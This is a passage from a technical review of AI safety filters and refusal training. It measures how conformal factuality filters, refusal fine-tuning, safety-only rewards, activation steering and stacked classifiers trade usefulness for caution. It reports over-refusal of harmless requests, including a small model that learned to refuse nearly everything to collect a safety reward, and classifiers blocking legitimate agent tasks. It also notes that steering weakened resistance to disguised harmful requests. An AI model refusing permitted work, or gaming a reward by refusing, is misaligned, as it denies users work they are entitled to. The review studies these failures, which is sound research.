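Mohri and Hashimoto's results resemble the upper part of this table. They applied the method to GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three test sets. On short biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by the same amount. They warned that stricter cut-offs might leave answers "uninformative or even empty". They also tried a weaker guarantee, which requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true, but found that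 it helped little.

### The jump at n / (n + 1)

The drop to an empty answer in the nine-answer example is a true jump, and the target at which it occurs depends only on n, the size of the calibration set. The position k is larger than n whenever the target is above n / (n + 1). With 30 checked answers, that limit is 30/31, or 96.8%. Just below the limit, the cut-off is the highest of the 30 numbers and some claims may survive, but just above it no claim survives, however certain it is. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem has the same limit, since it applies only when α is at least 1 / (n + 1).

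Checking more answers moves this jump, but adjusting the filter in finer steps or using a better scorer does not. A 95% target requires at least 19 checked answers, a 99% target 99, and a 99.9% target 999. With only the minimum number, the cut-off depends on a single false claim.

A small calibration set also limits how finely an operator can adjust the filter. With 30 answers, every target between 93.5% and 96.8% gives the same cut-off, so an operator who asks for 94% gets the filter for 96.8%. If a checker wrongly marks one high-scoring claim as false, that mistake alone can set the cut-off. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled all their claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Even so, when they repeatedly split their 50 questions into calibration and test halves, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.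 The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it may not hold for the one set an operator has.

### What remained at 90% and at 95%

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the loss at strict targets. Their systems searched Wikipedia up to three times for each question, using earlier results to write the next search, and then answered from the passages they found. Rehman and Yeh tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions each from HotpotQA (questions that need several documents), Natural Questions (real search queries) and TriviaQA (trivia). They randomly split each set of 60 into 30 calibration and 30 test questions, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

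Raising the target from 90% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from between 20% and 60%, depending on model and dataset, to between 4% and 31%. The share of questions that still got any answer fell from between 32% and 78% to between 10% and 51%. GPT-4o-mini had both the worst and the best results for claims kept:

| Target | Position among 30 | Natural Questions: claims kept | Natural Questions: questions answered | TriviaQA: claims kept | TriviaQA: questions answered |
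|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25th | 45% | 65% | 81% | 93% |
| 85% | 27th | 30% | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| 90% | 28th | 20% | 32% | 60% | 78% |
| 92.5% | 29th | 12% | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 95% | 30th | 4% | 10% | 31% | 48% |
| Above 96.8% | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rehman and Yeh did not run the experiment for the last row; its result follows from the rule. On TriviaQA, the jump at 96.8% would reduce the share of questions answered from 48% to zero.

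The official success figures don't show this loss of usefulness, because an empty answer counts as fully supported by the evidence. With a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of outputs counted as fully supported, compared with between 56% and 76% without filtering. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's figure was 96.4%, but empty answers made up 90.3 points of that, so only about 6 questions in 100 got a non-empty, fully supported answer. The filter also did little for the non-empty answers, of which 70% were fully supported at a target of 80% and 72% at a target of 95%.

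Deleting whole answers at random would have kept more claims than the filter did. To match the filter's 96.4% of outputs without an unsupported claim, at most 3.6% of outputs may contain one. At most 44.4% of the unfiltered answers contained one, so random deletion could have left at least 8% of all answers untouched, and with them about 8% of all claims, compared with the 4.4% of claims the filter kept. The filter probably did worse because its score multiplied a passage's similarity to the question by the passage's similarity to the claim. That measures whether a claim is on topic, and a false claim about the right subject can score as high as a true one.

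These samples are small. An answer rate of 10% means three answers among 30 test questions, and the 100 splits reshuffle the same 60 answers. The models are also old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the test in October with GPT-6 Luna and let the model decide when to stop searching. On HotpotQA, the evidence supported 88% of its claims before any filtering. With a 92.5% target, the filter kept 49% of claims and left 67% of questions with an answer. With a 95% target, it kept 24% of claims and left 36% of questions with an answer. With 30 calibration answers, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% moved the cut-off from the second-highest number to the highest, which removed nearly half the remaining answers. The filter did make the answers it kept more reliable in this test. On Natural Questions, the share of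 non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 65% without filtering to 89% at the 95% target, though only 17% of questions still had an answer.

### Measures that penalise empty answers

An operator who looks only at the share of outputs without a false claim will always be told that a stricter filter is better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, proposed four measures to correct this:

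- The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty outputs in which every claim is true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to work out the answer to the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, counted only over questions where the unfiltered answer had been sufficient.

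The last measure isolates the damage done by the filter. A filter cannot add information, so an answer that was useless before filtering should not count against it. Sufficient correctness also detects when the filter keeps a few true but irrelevant remarks and deletes the sentence that answered the question, which the non-empty rate misses.

Chen and colleagues tested models with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and gave the answering model a reference text that contained the information it needed. The filter still had low usefulness at high targets because so many outputs were empty. These empty outputs were failures, since the answer was available.

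The guarantee also failed when the calibration answers differed from the answers being filtered. In one test, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off with 50 answers by GPT-4 and then filtered the answers of a smaller model. The share of outputs without a false claim fell below the target, especially at high targets and most of all in mathematics. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which the model rated as claims it might have written. Factuality dropped sharply as they replaced more claims.

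They then also put such false claims into the calibration answers. With 25% in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration answers, factuality remained far below the target. With 25% in both, it recovered, but many more answers came back empty. An operator who underestimates the share of false claims therefore loses the guarantee, but calibrating for a high share makes the system less useful.

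### Better scores

In the bell-curve table, the good scorer kept more than twice as many true claims as the weak one at a 95% target, which suggests improving the scorer first. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) combined four scores and trained the weights to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%, a large improvement, but the filter still deleted most of the average answer.

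A larger scoring model is not necessarily better. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the 32-billion version at preserving sufficient answers. Asking a model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, as the problems with tied scores in content filters would suggest. Averaging several ratings also helped. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement matched or beat the language models that rated their own confidence. Chen and colleagues report that it uses more than 100 times less computation, though their own estimates for a single pass show about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b.

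Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, blame part of the over-deletion on using only the worst false claim in each calibration answer, because one bad score can then shift the cut-off. Their filter sorts an answer's claims from most to least likely and keeps adding claims until the next one would bring the product of their scores below the cut-off. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80 and a cut-off of 0.90, it keeps the first three claims, whose product is 0.92. The product directly estimates the chance that all the kept claims are right. When combined with scores from several language models, the filter kept substantially more claims than earlier methods at the same target.

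*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the result depends on both the scorer and how many false claims the model makes in the first place, so a stronger model or better source documents can also help.

### Keeping chains of reasoning whole

The number of claims that survive filtering can overstate how much a reader can use. In a mathematical argument, a filter that judges claims one at a time may delete step 2 and keep step 3, which depends on it. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to map which steps depend on which, and kept a step only if everything it relied on also survived. On competition problems, 90% of the filtered answers met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims.

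Yet only 64% of the error-free outputs at that target contained a correct final answer, the same rate as with the older filter. The extra coherence was more useful when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered text back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%, but only to 26% when the model started from claims filtered one at a time. The method needs text with a clear logical structure. The maps made no sense for biographies, and GPT-4o had trouble mapping long arguments.

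*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) keeps or discards whole answers instead of removing individual claims. For each question, the system generates 20 complete answers, multiplies the claim scores within each one, and discards the answers whose product is below a calibrated cut-off. It then picks at random from the remaining options, which always include saying that it does not know. On mathematics problems, filtering claim by claim left a very high share of answers incomplete even at a target of 60%, while choosing between whole answers lost much less. Missing claims matter less in biographies, because a partial biography is still worth reading and half a proof usually isn't. A language model judging the biographies preferred the new method's answers when it gave one, but preferred the heavily cut versions when refusals were included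 in the average.

Another approach is to repair an answer while the model is writing it. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check each step of a scientific argument as it appears and have the model replace any step that fails. With a 90% target, their system kept 80% of claims, compared with 65% for filtering claims independently, and needed 2.3 times as much computation. Here too, stricter checking had a drawback, as adding the scientific checks to the other components raised the share of valid reasoning on physics problems from 87.6% to 91.7% but lowered the share of correct answers from 52.4% to 50.1%. The computation figures are hard to reconcile because the paper reports that versions with fewer components needed more computation than the full system.

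### Letting the target vary with the question

Cherian and colleagues also reversed the usual method by fixing how much of the answer to keep and letting the guarantee vary. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Their method chooses a guarantee level for each question so that at least 70% of the claims usually remain, and reports that level to the user. In their tests, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors.

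This avoids the collapse in usefulness by weakening the guarantee instead. Noh and colleagues object that high-risk uses need a fixed guarantee level, and a doctor may well have no use for an answer with a 37% chance of containing an error. But a filter with a fixed level would have removed almost all of that answer, and the weaker guarantee at least shows that the answer needs checking.

Noh and colleagues instead keep the target fixed and calculate a separate cut-off for each type of question, so that errors on hard topics do not make the cut-off stricter for easy ones. Each type then needs its own checked answers, and the jump applies to each type separately. An operator with 1,000 checked answers could set a target as high as 99.9% for all questions together. If those answers were split evenly over 60 topics, each topic would have only 16 or 17, and a 95% target would delete every answer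 on every topic.

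## Refusal learned by the model itself

Content and factuality filters check the text that goes into a language model or comes out of it. The model also refuses some requests itself because its developer trained it to. Its strictness has no single setting and depends on how many refusals the training data contain, what the training rewards, and any changes someone makes to the model's internal activations while it runs.

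### Training on examples of refusal

The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with good answers, and training makes those replies more likely. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small set of safety examples made open models much safer, but that too many made them overcautious.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tried the extreme case. They trained five models on nothing but refusals and tested them along the way on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. Two of the models changed as follows:

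| Training steps | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 79.9% | 8.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 92.7% | 9.4% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 92.0% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 38.6% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 65.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.9% |

Utility here is the share of harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. Llama still had 73.5% of its utility at step 5 and none at step 10. Each step used 32 examples, so 160 refusals were enough to remove the rest. Two other models, ALLaM and Fanar, collapsed over the same five steps. Qwen's utility fell steeply from 90% of its original level to 10% over about 30 steps. Nobody tested Llama between steps 5 and 10, so its utility could have fallen steeply over several steps or dropped at a single step. Part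 of the steepness comes from the training schedule, which raised the learning rate over the first five steps, so later steps changed the models more.

As Qwen became stricter, each further gain in refusals of harmful prompts also reduced its utility more. Between steps 5 and 10, the model lost about half a point of utility for each extra point of harmful prompts refused. Between steps 10 and 20, it lost about six. These rates come from an automatic judge, which undercounted refusals of harmless prompts. On a balanced sample that people also checked, the judge put the rate of these refusals at 16.7%, while the people put it at 23.3%.

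Mixing in ordinary examples prevents the collapse. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, Qwen refused 18.8% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones. With 30% refusals, it refused 30.6% and 96.0%. The loss over this range is gradual, so most of the utility must disappear between 30% and 100% refusals, where Zbib and colleagues tested no mixtures. They warn that the amount of training also differed between mixtures, so the share of refusals may not be the only cause.

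Qwen trained on the 5% mixture had almost the same refusal rates as Qwen at step 10 of training on refusals alone. The ordinary examples kept its training from running past a reasonable operating point but did not improve its trade-off curve. They did improve ALLaM's curve. After training on refusals alone, ALLaM refused 92.3% of harmful prompts and 30.0% of harmless ones. With the best mixture, it refused the same share of harmful prompts but only 16.5% of harmless ones.

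The same recipe can also produce very different models. After the fine-tuning, Zbib and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. One Llama run produced a model that refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones. Another produced a model that was worse on both measures, refusing 74.8% of harmless prompts and 89.3% of harmful ones. The two runs differed in the order of examples in the training file, but the software reshuffled the examples, so the cause is unclear.

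Two other studies varied the mix of training examples. *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples while training models on school mathematics, and found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined safety examples with examples meant to reduce over-refusal, and got the most balanced results with 1,200 of each.

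### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

A request such as "how to kill a Python process" shares its wording with dangerous requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, and found that refusals of harmful prompts and of such harmless look-alikes rose together. They explain this with an approximation for how training on one request x affects another request x′:

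change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests respond to small changes in its parameters. If K is large, any change that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. K between harmful prompts and their look-alikes stayed high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the models to tell the two apart. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly attributes over-refusal to surface words that harmless requests share with harmful ones. It adds that when training suppresses harmful answers more strongly, it often does so by making the model refuse a broader range of requests.

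This spillover can grow before anyone sees a refusal. While Lu and colleagues trained the smallest model, its probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%, although its general abilities stayed intact. A model that always gives its most likely reply starts refusing only when a refusal becomes more likely than every other reply. The number of refusals can therefore stay the same while their probability rises, and the model may then start refusing many similar requests within a few training steps.

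### Over-refusal across models

*OR-Bench* (2024) was the first large benchmark for over-refusal. It contains 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, including a harder subset of 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, so that a model cannot score well simply by answering everything. The paper compares safety and over-refusal across 32 models from eight families.

Within one model, more safety training usually means more over-refusal. It would be easy to assume that the safest models are also the ones that refuse the most harmless requests, but newer measurements do not support this. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers (r = −0.032). Five of them had these results on OR-Bench:

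| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two findings are compatible because each model has its own trade-off curve. Making Qwen stricter would still reduce its utility, but Qwen is on a much better curve than Airavata, an Indian model that does badly on both safety and utility. Al Hasan and Biswas also count a harmful prompt as handled safely if the reply contains nothing harmful, whereas Zbib and colleagues count only refusals. The difference matters because in 44 cases where a model did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, human reviewers judged only 25 of the replies to be harmful. All 21 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the near-zero correlation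 may not hold for the strongest current ones.

Rates of over-refusal also depend heavily on the test. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. Llama 2 models refused many more of these prompts than of those in a pool built by OR-Bench's method, where they refused relatively few. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate changed less. A model that refuses few prompts on an easier test may therefore still refuse many harmless requests from users whose work lies near the boundary.

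### Rewards that a refusal can satisfy

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the kinds that earn higher rewards become more likely. If the reward measures only safety, refusing any question earns a high reward.

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, ran into this problem while developing Boundary Guidance, a method for models whose answers pass through an external safety classifier. The usual approach is to train the model to avoid being blocked, but this can push its answers to just below the classifier's cut-off, where the classifier makes the most mistakes. Let t be the classifier's score for an answer, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The value of showing the answer falls as t rises, and the value of blocking it rises. At the best cut-off the two are equal, so the system as a whole does worst there and better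 on either side. Ball and Haupt therefore reward distance from the cut-off, which they set at 0.5:

reward = helpfulness + | t − 0.5 |

With this reward, harmful answers became rarer in all four trained models, and average helpfulness rose or stayed about the same. Without the helpfulness term, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, began to refuse nearly everything. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a scale where 1 means no value and 4 a full answer, so it lost almost nine-tenths of its score above the minimum. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it scores close to t = 0 and gets nearly the maximum reward whatever the question. About 62% of the training prompts were harmful questions or attempts to get past safeguards, and refusals learned on those probably spread to the rest.

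The three larger models did not collapse when trained with the same safety-only reward. Their average helpfulness rose slightly, and Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model collapsed because it lacked the capacity to find anything better than refusing. But when they trained the model with 7 billion parameters against a weaker classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, its average helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The experiments compare each model only before and after a single training run, so they cannot show how suddenly the smallest model lost its usefulness.

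### Changing activations while the model runs

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can run the model on examples of behaviour they want and behaviour they don't want, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting list, w, is a direction that separates the two kinds of behaviour. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

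new activations = h + α × w

The number α sets the strength of steering, so steering can adjust learned refusal by degrees, though the scale differs from model to model. When Lu and colleagues tuned one steering method to keep three models about as safe as the alternatives did, they needed strengths of 0.1, 1 and 3.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, used steering to reduce over-refusal in four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and then checked what else had changed. They compared five methods, all set up to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the results for the method that subtracts one average from the other:

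| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | 43% → 58% | 52% → 86% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55% → 48% | 62% → 59% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45% → 50% | 19% → 18% |
| Safe on plain harmful requests | 97% → 93% | 88% → 86% |
| Safe on harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards | 55% → 27% | 60% → 44% |

Steering largely preserved general abilities. The differences in knowledge, mathematics and fluency were not statistically significant, except with one method on Qwen, which cut its knowledge score from 62% to 33% and its mathematics score from 19% to 2%. Safety on plain harmful requests also mostly held, but resistance to disguised requests degraded in every model. On disguised requests, steering mostly moved the model along the trade-off curve, so that it answered more harmless prompts but also complied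 with more harmful ones. An operator who tested only plain requests would miss this and conclude that steering had improved the curve. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests affects both.

Despite its title, the paper contains no evidence of a cliff as the strength α increases. For four of the five methods, Goyal and Daumé tried several strengths but reported only the best one. The fifth method removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one, so it has no α to vary. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether usefulness drops suddenly, falls steeply over a short range or declines gradually. In principle, a small change in α changes the probability of each reply only slightly. The model switches from answering a prompt to refusing it when a refusal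 becomes the most likely reply. The share of prompts answered falls gradually if prompts switch at different strengths, but it would fall steeply if most switched at nearly the same strength.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that a reader would notice. On Qwen2.5 7B, Lu and colleagues found that a steering method called Surgical left the general knowledge score at 71%, but a language model judge rated the steered model's answers better than the unsteered model's in only 35.7% of comparisons.

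### Graded help instead of yes or no

The creators of *OR-Bench* called refusal "a false binary", because a model can often respond usefully without supplying anything harmful. OpenAI built a training method on this idea. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company first trains a model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then applies reinforcement learning with the reward

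r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a question has both innocent and dangerous uses. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which also gives 0.1. A safe overview that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The multiplication means that a bare refusal can't earn a high reward, so the model has no reason to settle on refusing everything, as the smallest model did in Ball and Haupt's safety-only test.

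OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained on refusals and the other with a new method. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method improved safety on questions with both innocent and dangerous uses and kept it about the same on the rest. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point out of four on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers and 87% of the other's as safe, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe, but the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

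Greater helpfulness at equal or better safety means the method moved the trade-off curve. But the headline figures overstate the gain for legitimate users. A bare refusal scores 1 point on the helpfulness scale and a reply that offers safety education scores 2, so much of the improvement on malicious prompts may consist of more informative refusals. Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, which leaves out the prompts each model answered unsafely.

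An easier remedy is to change the wording of the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the rationale that follows it. Kim and Kim trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, with or without the stock phrase. Removing the phrase raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 39% to 71%. The share of harmful prompts it complied with stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the rationale named the specific danger in the request, the model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

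The stock phrase makes the model less useful because it is repeated. Putting "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every rationale cut the share of XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase doesn't express a refusal. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%. In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal phrase only to examples that contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, while its answers to most other questions hardly changed.

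Training on rationales probably improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness, while slightly increasing compliance with harmful requests. On four benchmarks of disguised harmful requests, Llama complied with an average of 20% after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on the full refusals, so the large gain in usefulness did not come from a general loss of caution. The two models' general abilities were also about the same.

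Lu and colleagues propose contrastive refinement, which acts directly on the similarity K. Before safety training, they show the model 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes, and adjust its middle layers so that the activations for the two groups move apart. Ordinary safety training follows, and the refusals it teaches spread less to the look-alikes. On Qwen2.5 7B, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. Adding the same look-alikes to the ordinary training data raised the share answered only to 53%. On the smallest model, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 72% to 83%, and the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81%.

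This method also moves the curve, but it somewhat reduces the model's general ability, which neither axis measures. Llama 3 8B's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and the judge preferred its answers to those of the conventionally trained model in 46% of comparisons.

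## Small error rates that multiply over many steps and stacked filters

Refusal rates for trained models are mostly measured on single prompts. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task, may send hundreds of requests before it finishes, and a filter can block any of them. A false positive rate that hardly anyone would notice in a chat can therefore stop most long tasks.

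### The share of tasks that finish

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks each harmless request with probability p, independently of the others, and a single block ends the task. One request gets through with probability 1 − p and two in a row with probability (1 − p)², so for n steps

share of tasks that finish = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The same multiplication made it hard to keep every claim in a long answer true. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 22.6 steps on a set of office tasks in law, banking and consulting, while a Gemini model averaged 59.4. The last column below represents a much longer job.

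| False positive rate per step | 1 step | 23 steps | 59 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 89% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 98% | 63% | 30% | 2% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2% lowers utility by 1.5 points for people who ask single questions, but it stops nearly all the 200-step tasks that would have finished at 0.5%. In the bell-curve model of a content filter, the same change raises the detection rate from 66% to 83%, so an operator who tested only single questions would probably accept it.

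Utility falls steeply but continuously as the per-step error rate p rises. With 200 steps, it drops from 90% to 10% as p goes from 0.05% to 1.14%. The width of that range is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so at 2,000 steps it is only about 0.1 percentage points. Usefulness can also collapse when the filter stays the same. At a constant p of 0.1%, 90% of 100-step tasks finish but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks do, so an operator whose agents start taking on longer tasks can lose most of those tasks.

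A fallback makes the loss more gradual. If a weaker model takes over at the first block and keeps the task to the end, then

average share of steps done by the stronger model = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

Suppose a task has 200 steps and a filter wrongly blocks each step with an independent probability of 0.5%. If the system returns the work it did before the first block, it completes 63% of the steps on average. At an error rate of 2%, it completes 24%. If the system instead refuses the whole task after any block, only 37% of tasks finish at the 0.5% rate and 2% at the 2% rate.

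### Several filters in a row

The same arithmetic applies when one request has to pass several filters. If ten independent filters each block 5% of harmless requests, about 60% get through (0.95^10). If the filters aren't independent, the share can range from 50%, when no two filters block the same request, to 95%, when they all block the same ones.

Operators stack filters because each one catches something the others miss. If each of the ten filters detects only 30% of harmful requests, together they detect 97%, but they also block 40% of harmless ones. Much of this overblocking happens because any one filter can block a request. If the ten scores follow independent bell curves, an operator who adds them up and sets one cut-off on the total can also detect 97% of harmful requests while blocking about 5% of harmless ones.

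Another option is to flag conversations without blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds and give it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because Claude has already responded by then, a false flag mainly wastes a reviewer's time.

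### Blocks cluster by subject

Real blocks are far from independent. Suppose the average block rate is 0.5% per step, but all the blocks fall on one task in twenty, where the rate is 10%. Of the 200-step tasks, 95% finish, compared with 37% if blocks were independent, and practically none of the remaining 5% do. If each task has its own fixed rate, the lowest possible share of finished tasks is (1 − p)^n, where p is the average rate and n is the number of steps. Clustering therefore lets users as a whole finish more tasks, but some users can finish almost none of theirs.

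Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the frequency of blocks can vary between benchmarks. Vals AI ran the model, a September update, with two weaker models as fallbacks. The fallbacks were needed on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench. If tasks in both benchmarks were equally long, the block rate per step would have to be about 15 times as high in SRE Bench. Counting the assisted tasks as failures lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 85% to 79% and the SRE Bench score from 23% to 11%.

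A task's subject is a poor predictor of whether a filter will block it. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports no safety refusals in 200 tasks that involved fixing real security vulnerabilities. Yet in the tests for *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), the model failed all three attempts at a task worded like a penetration-test report. If refusals caused those failures, retrying did not help because the task itself triggered them.

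Tightening a filter can also reduce performance mostly in one kind of work. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with added safeguards, Mercor found that the model's score for diagnosing faults from system logs and similar data fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Its score for integration work fell by only two points, and any change in its score on the office tasks was within the margin of error.

### Agents' Last Exam and ProgramBench

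In June 2026, evaluators ran the original Fable 5 on long tasks while its classifiers diverted most biology and cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. One test was *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,490 professional tasks in 55 fields. Experts supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks, and software checks the results.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of these tasks and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. If each step had an independent 0.7% chance of being blocked, the same share of 60-step tasks would be blocked, but the actual blocks fell on science questions that the classifiers had labelled as cybersecurity or biology.

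| Agents' Last Exam | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it handled alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, all tasks | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5, tasks Fable 5 handled alone | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 24.0% |

The diverted tasks do not seem to have been harder, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better once they were included, so the lower pass rate on them was probably due to the switch. But the three rates for Fable 5 fit together only if about 15% of tasks were diverted, so the reported 35% must come from a different count or be wrong. Either way, the fallback kept the overall loss below one percentage point.

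Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* describes a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Fable 5's fallback rate on it was 100%, according to a chart in the Batch article. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, confirms that the classifiers blocked the tasks, presumably because working backwards from compiled code is also a hacking technique. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these blocks, scored between 84% and 93%, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%. A user whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 therefore lost about five points, while a user with no fallback could not do the tasks at all.

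Terminal-Bench shows a partial loss of the same kind. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. If those trials had counted as failures, the score could not have exceeded 79.1%. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, according to R&D World (2026).

A broad average can hide a large loss in one area. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's score on an index of economically useful tasks fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. These figures are for the model as it was launched. Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

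### Rates per request, per session and per task

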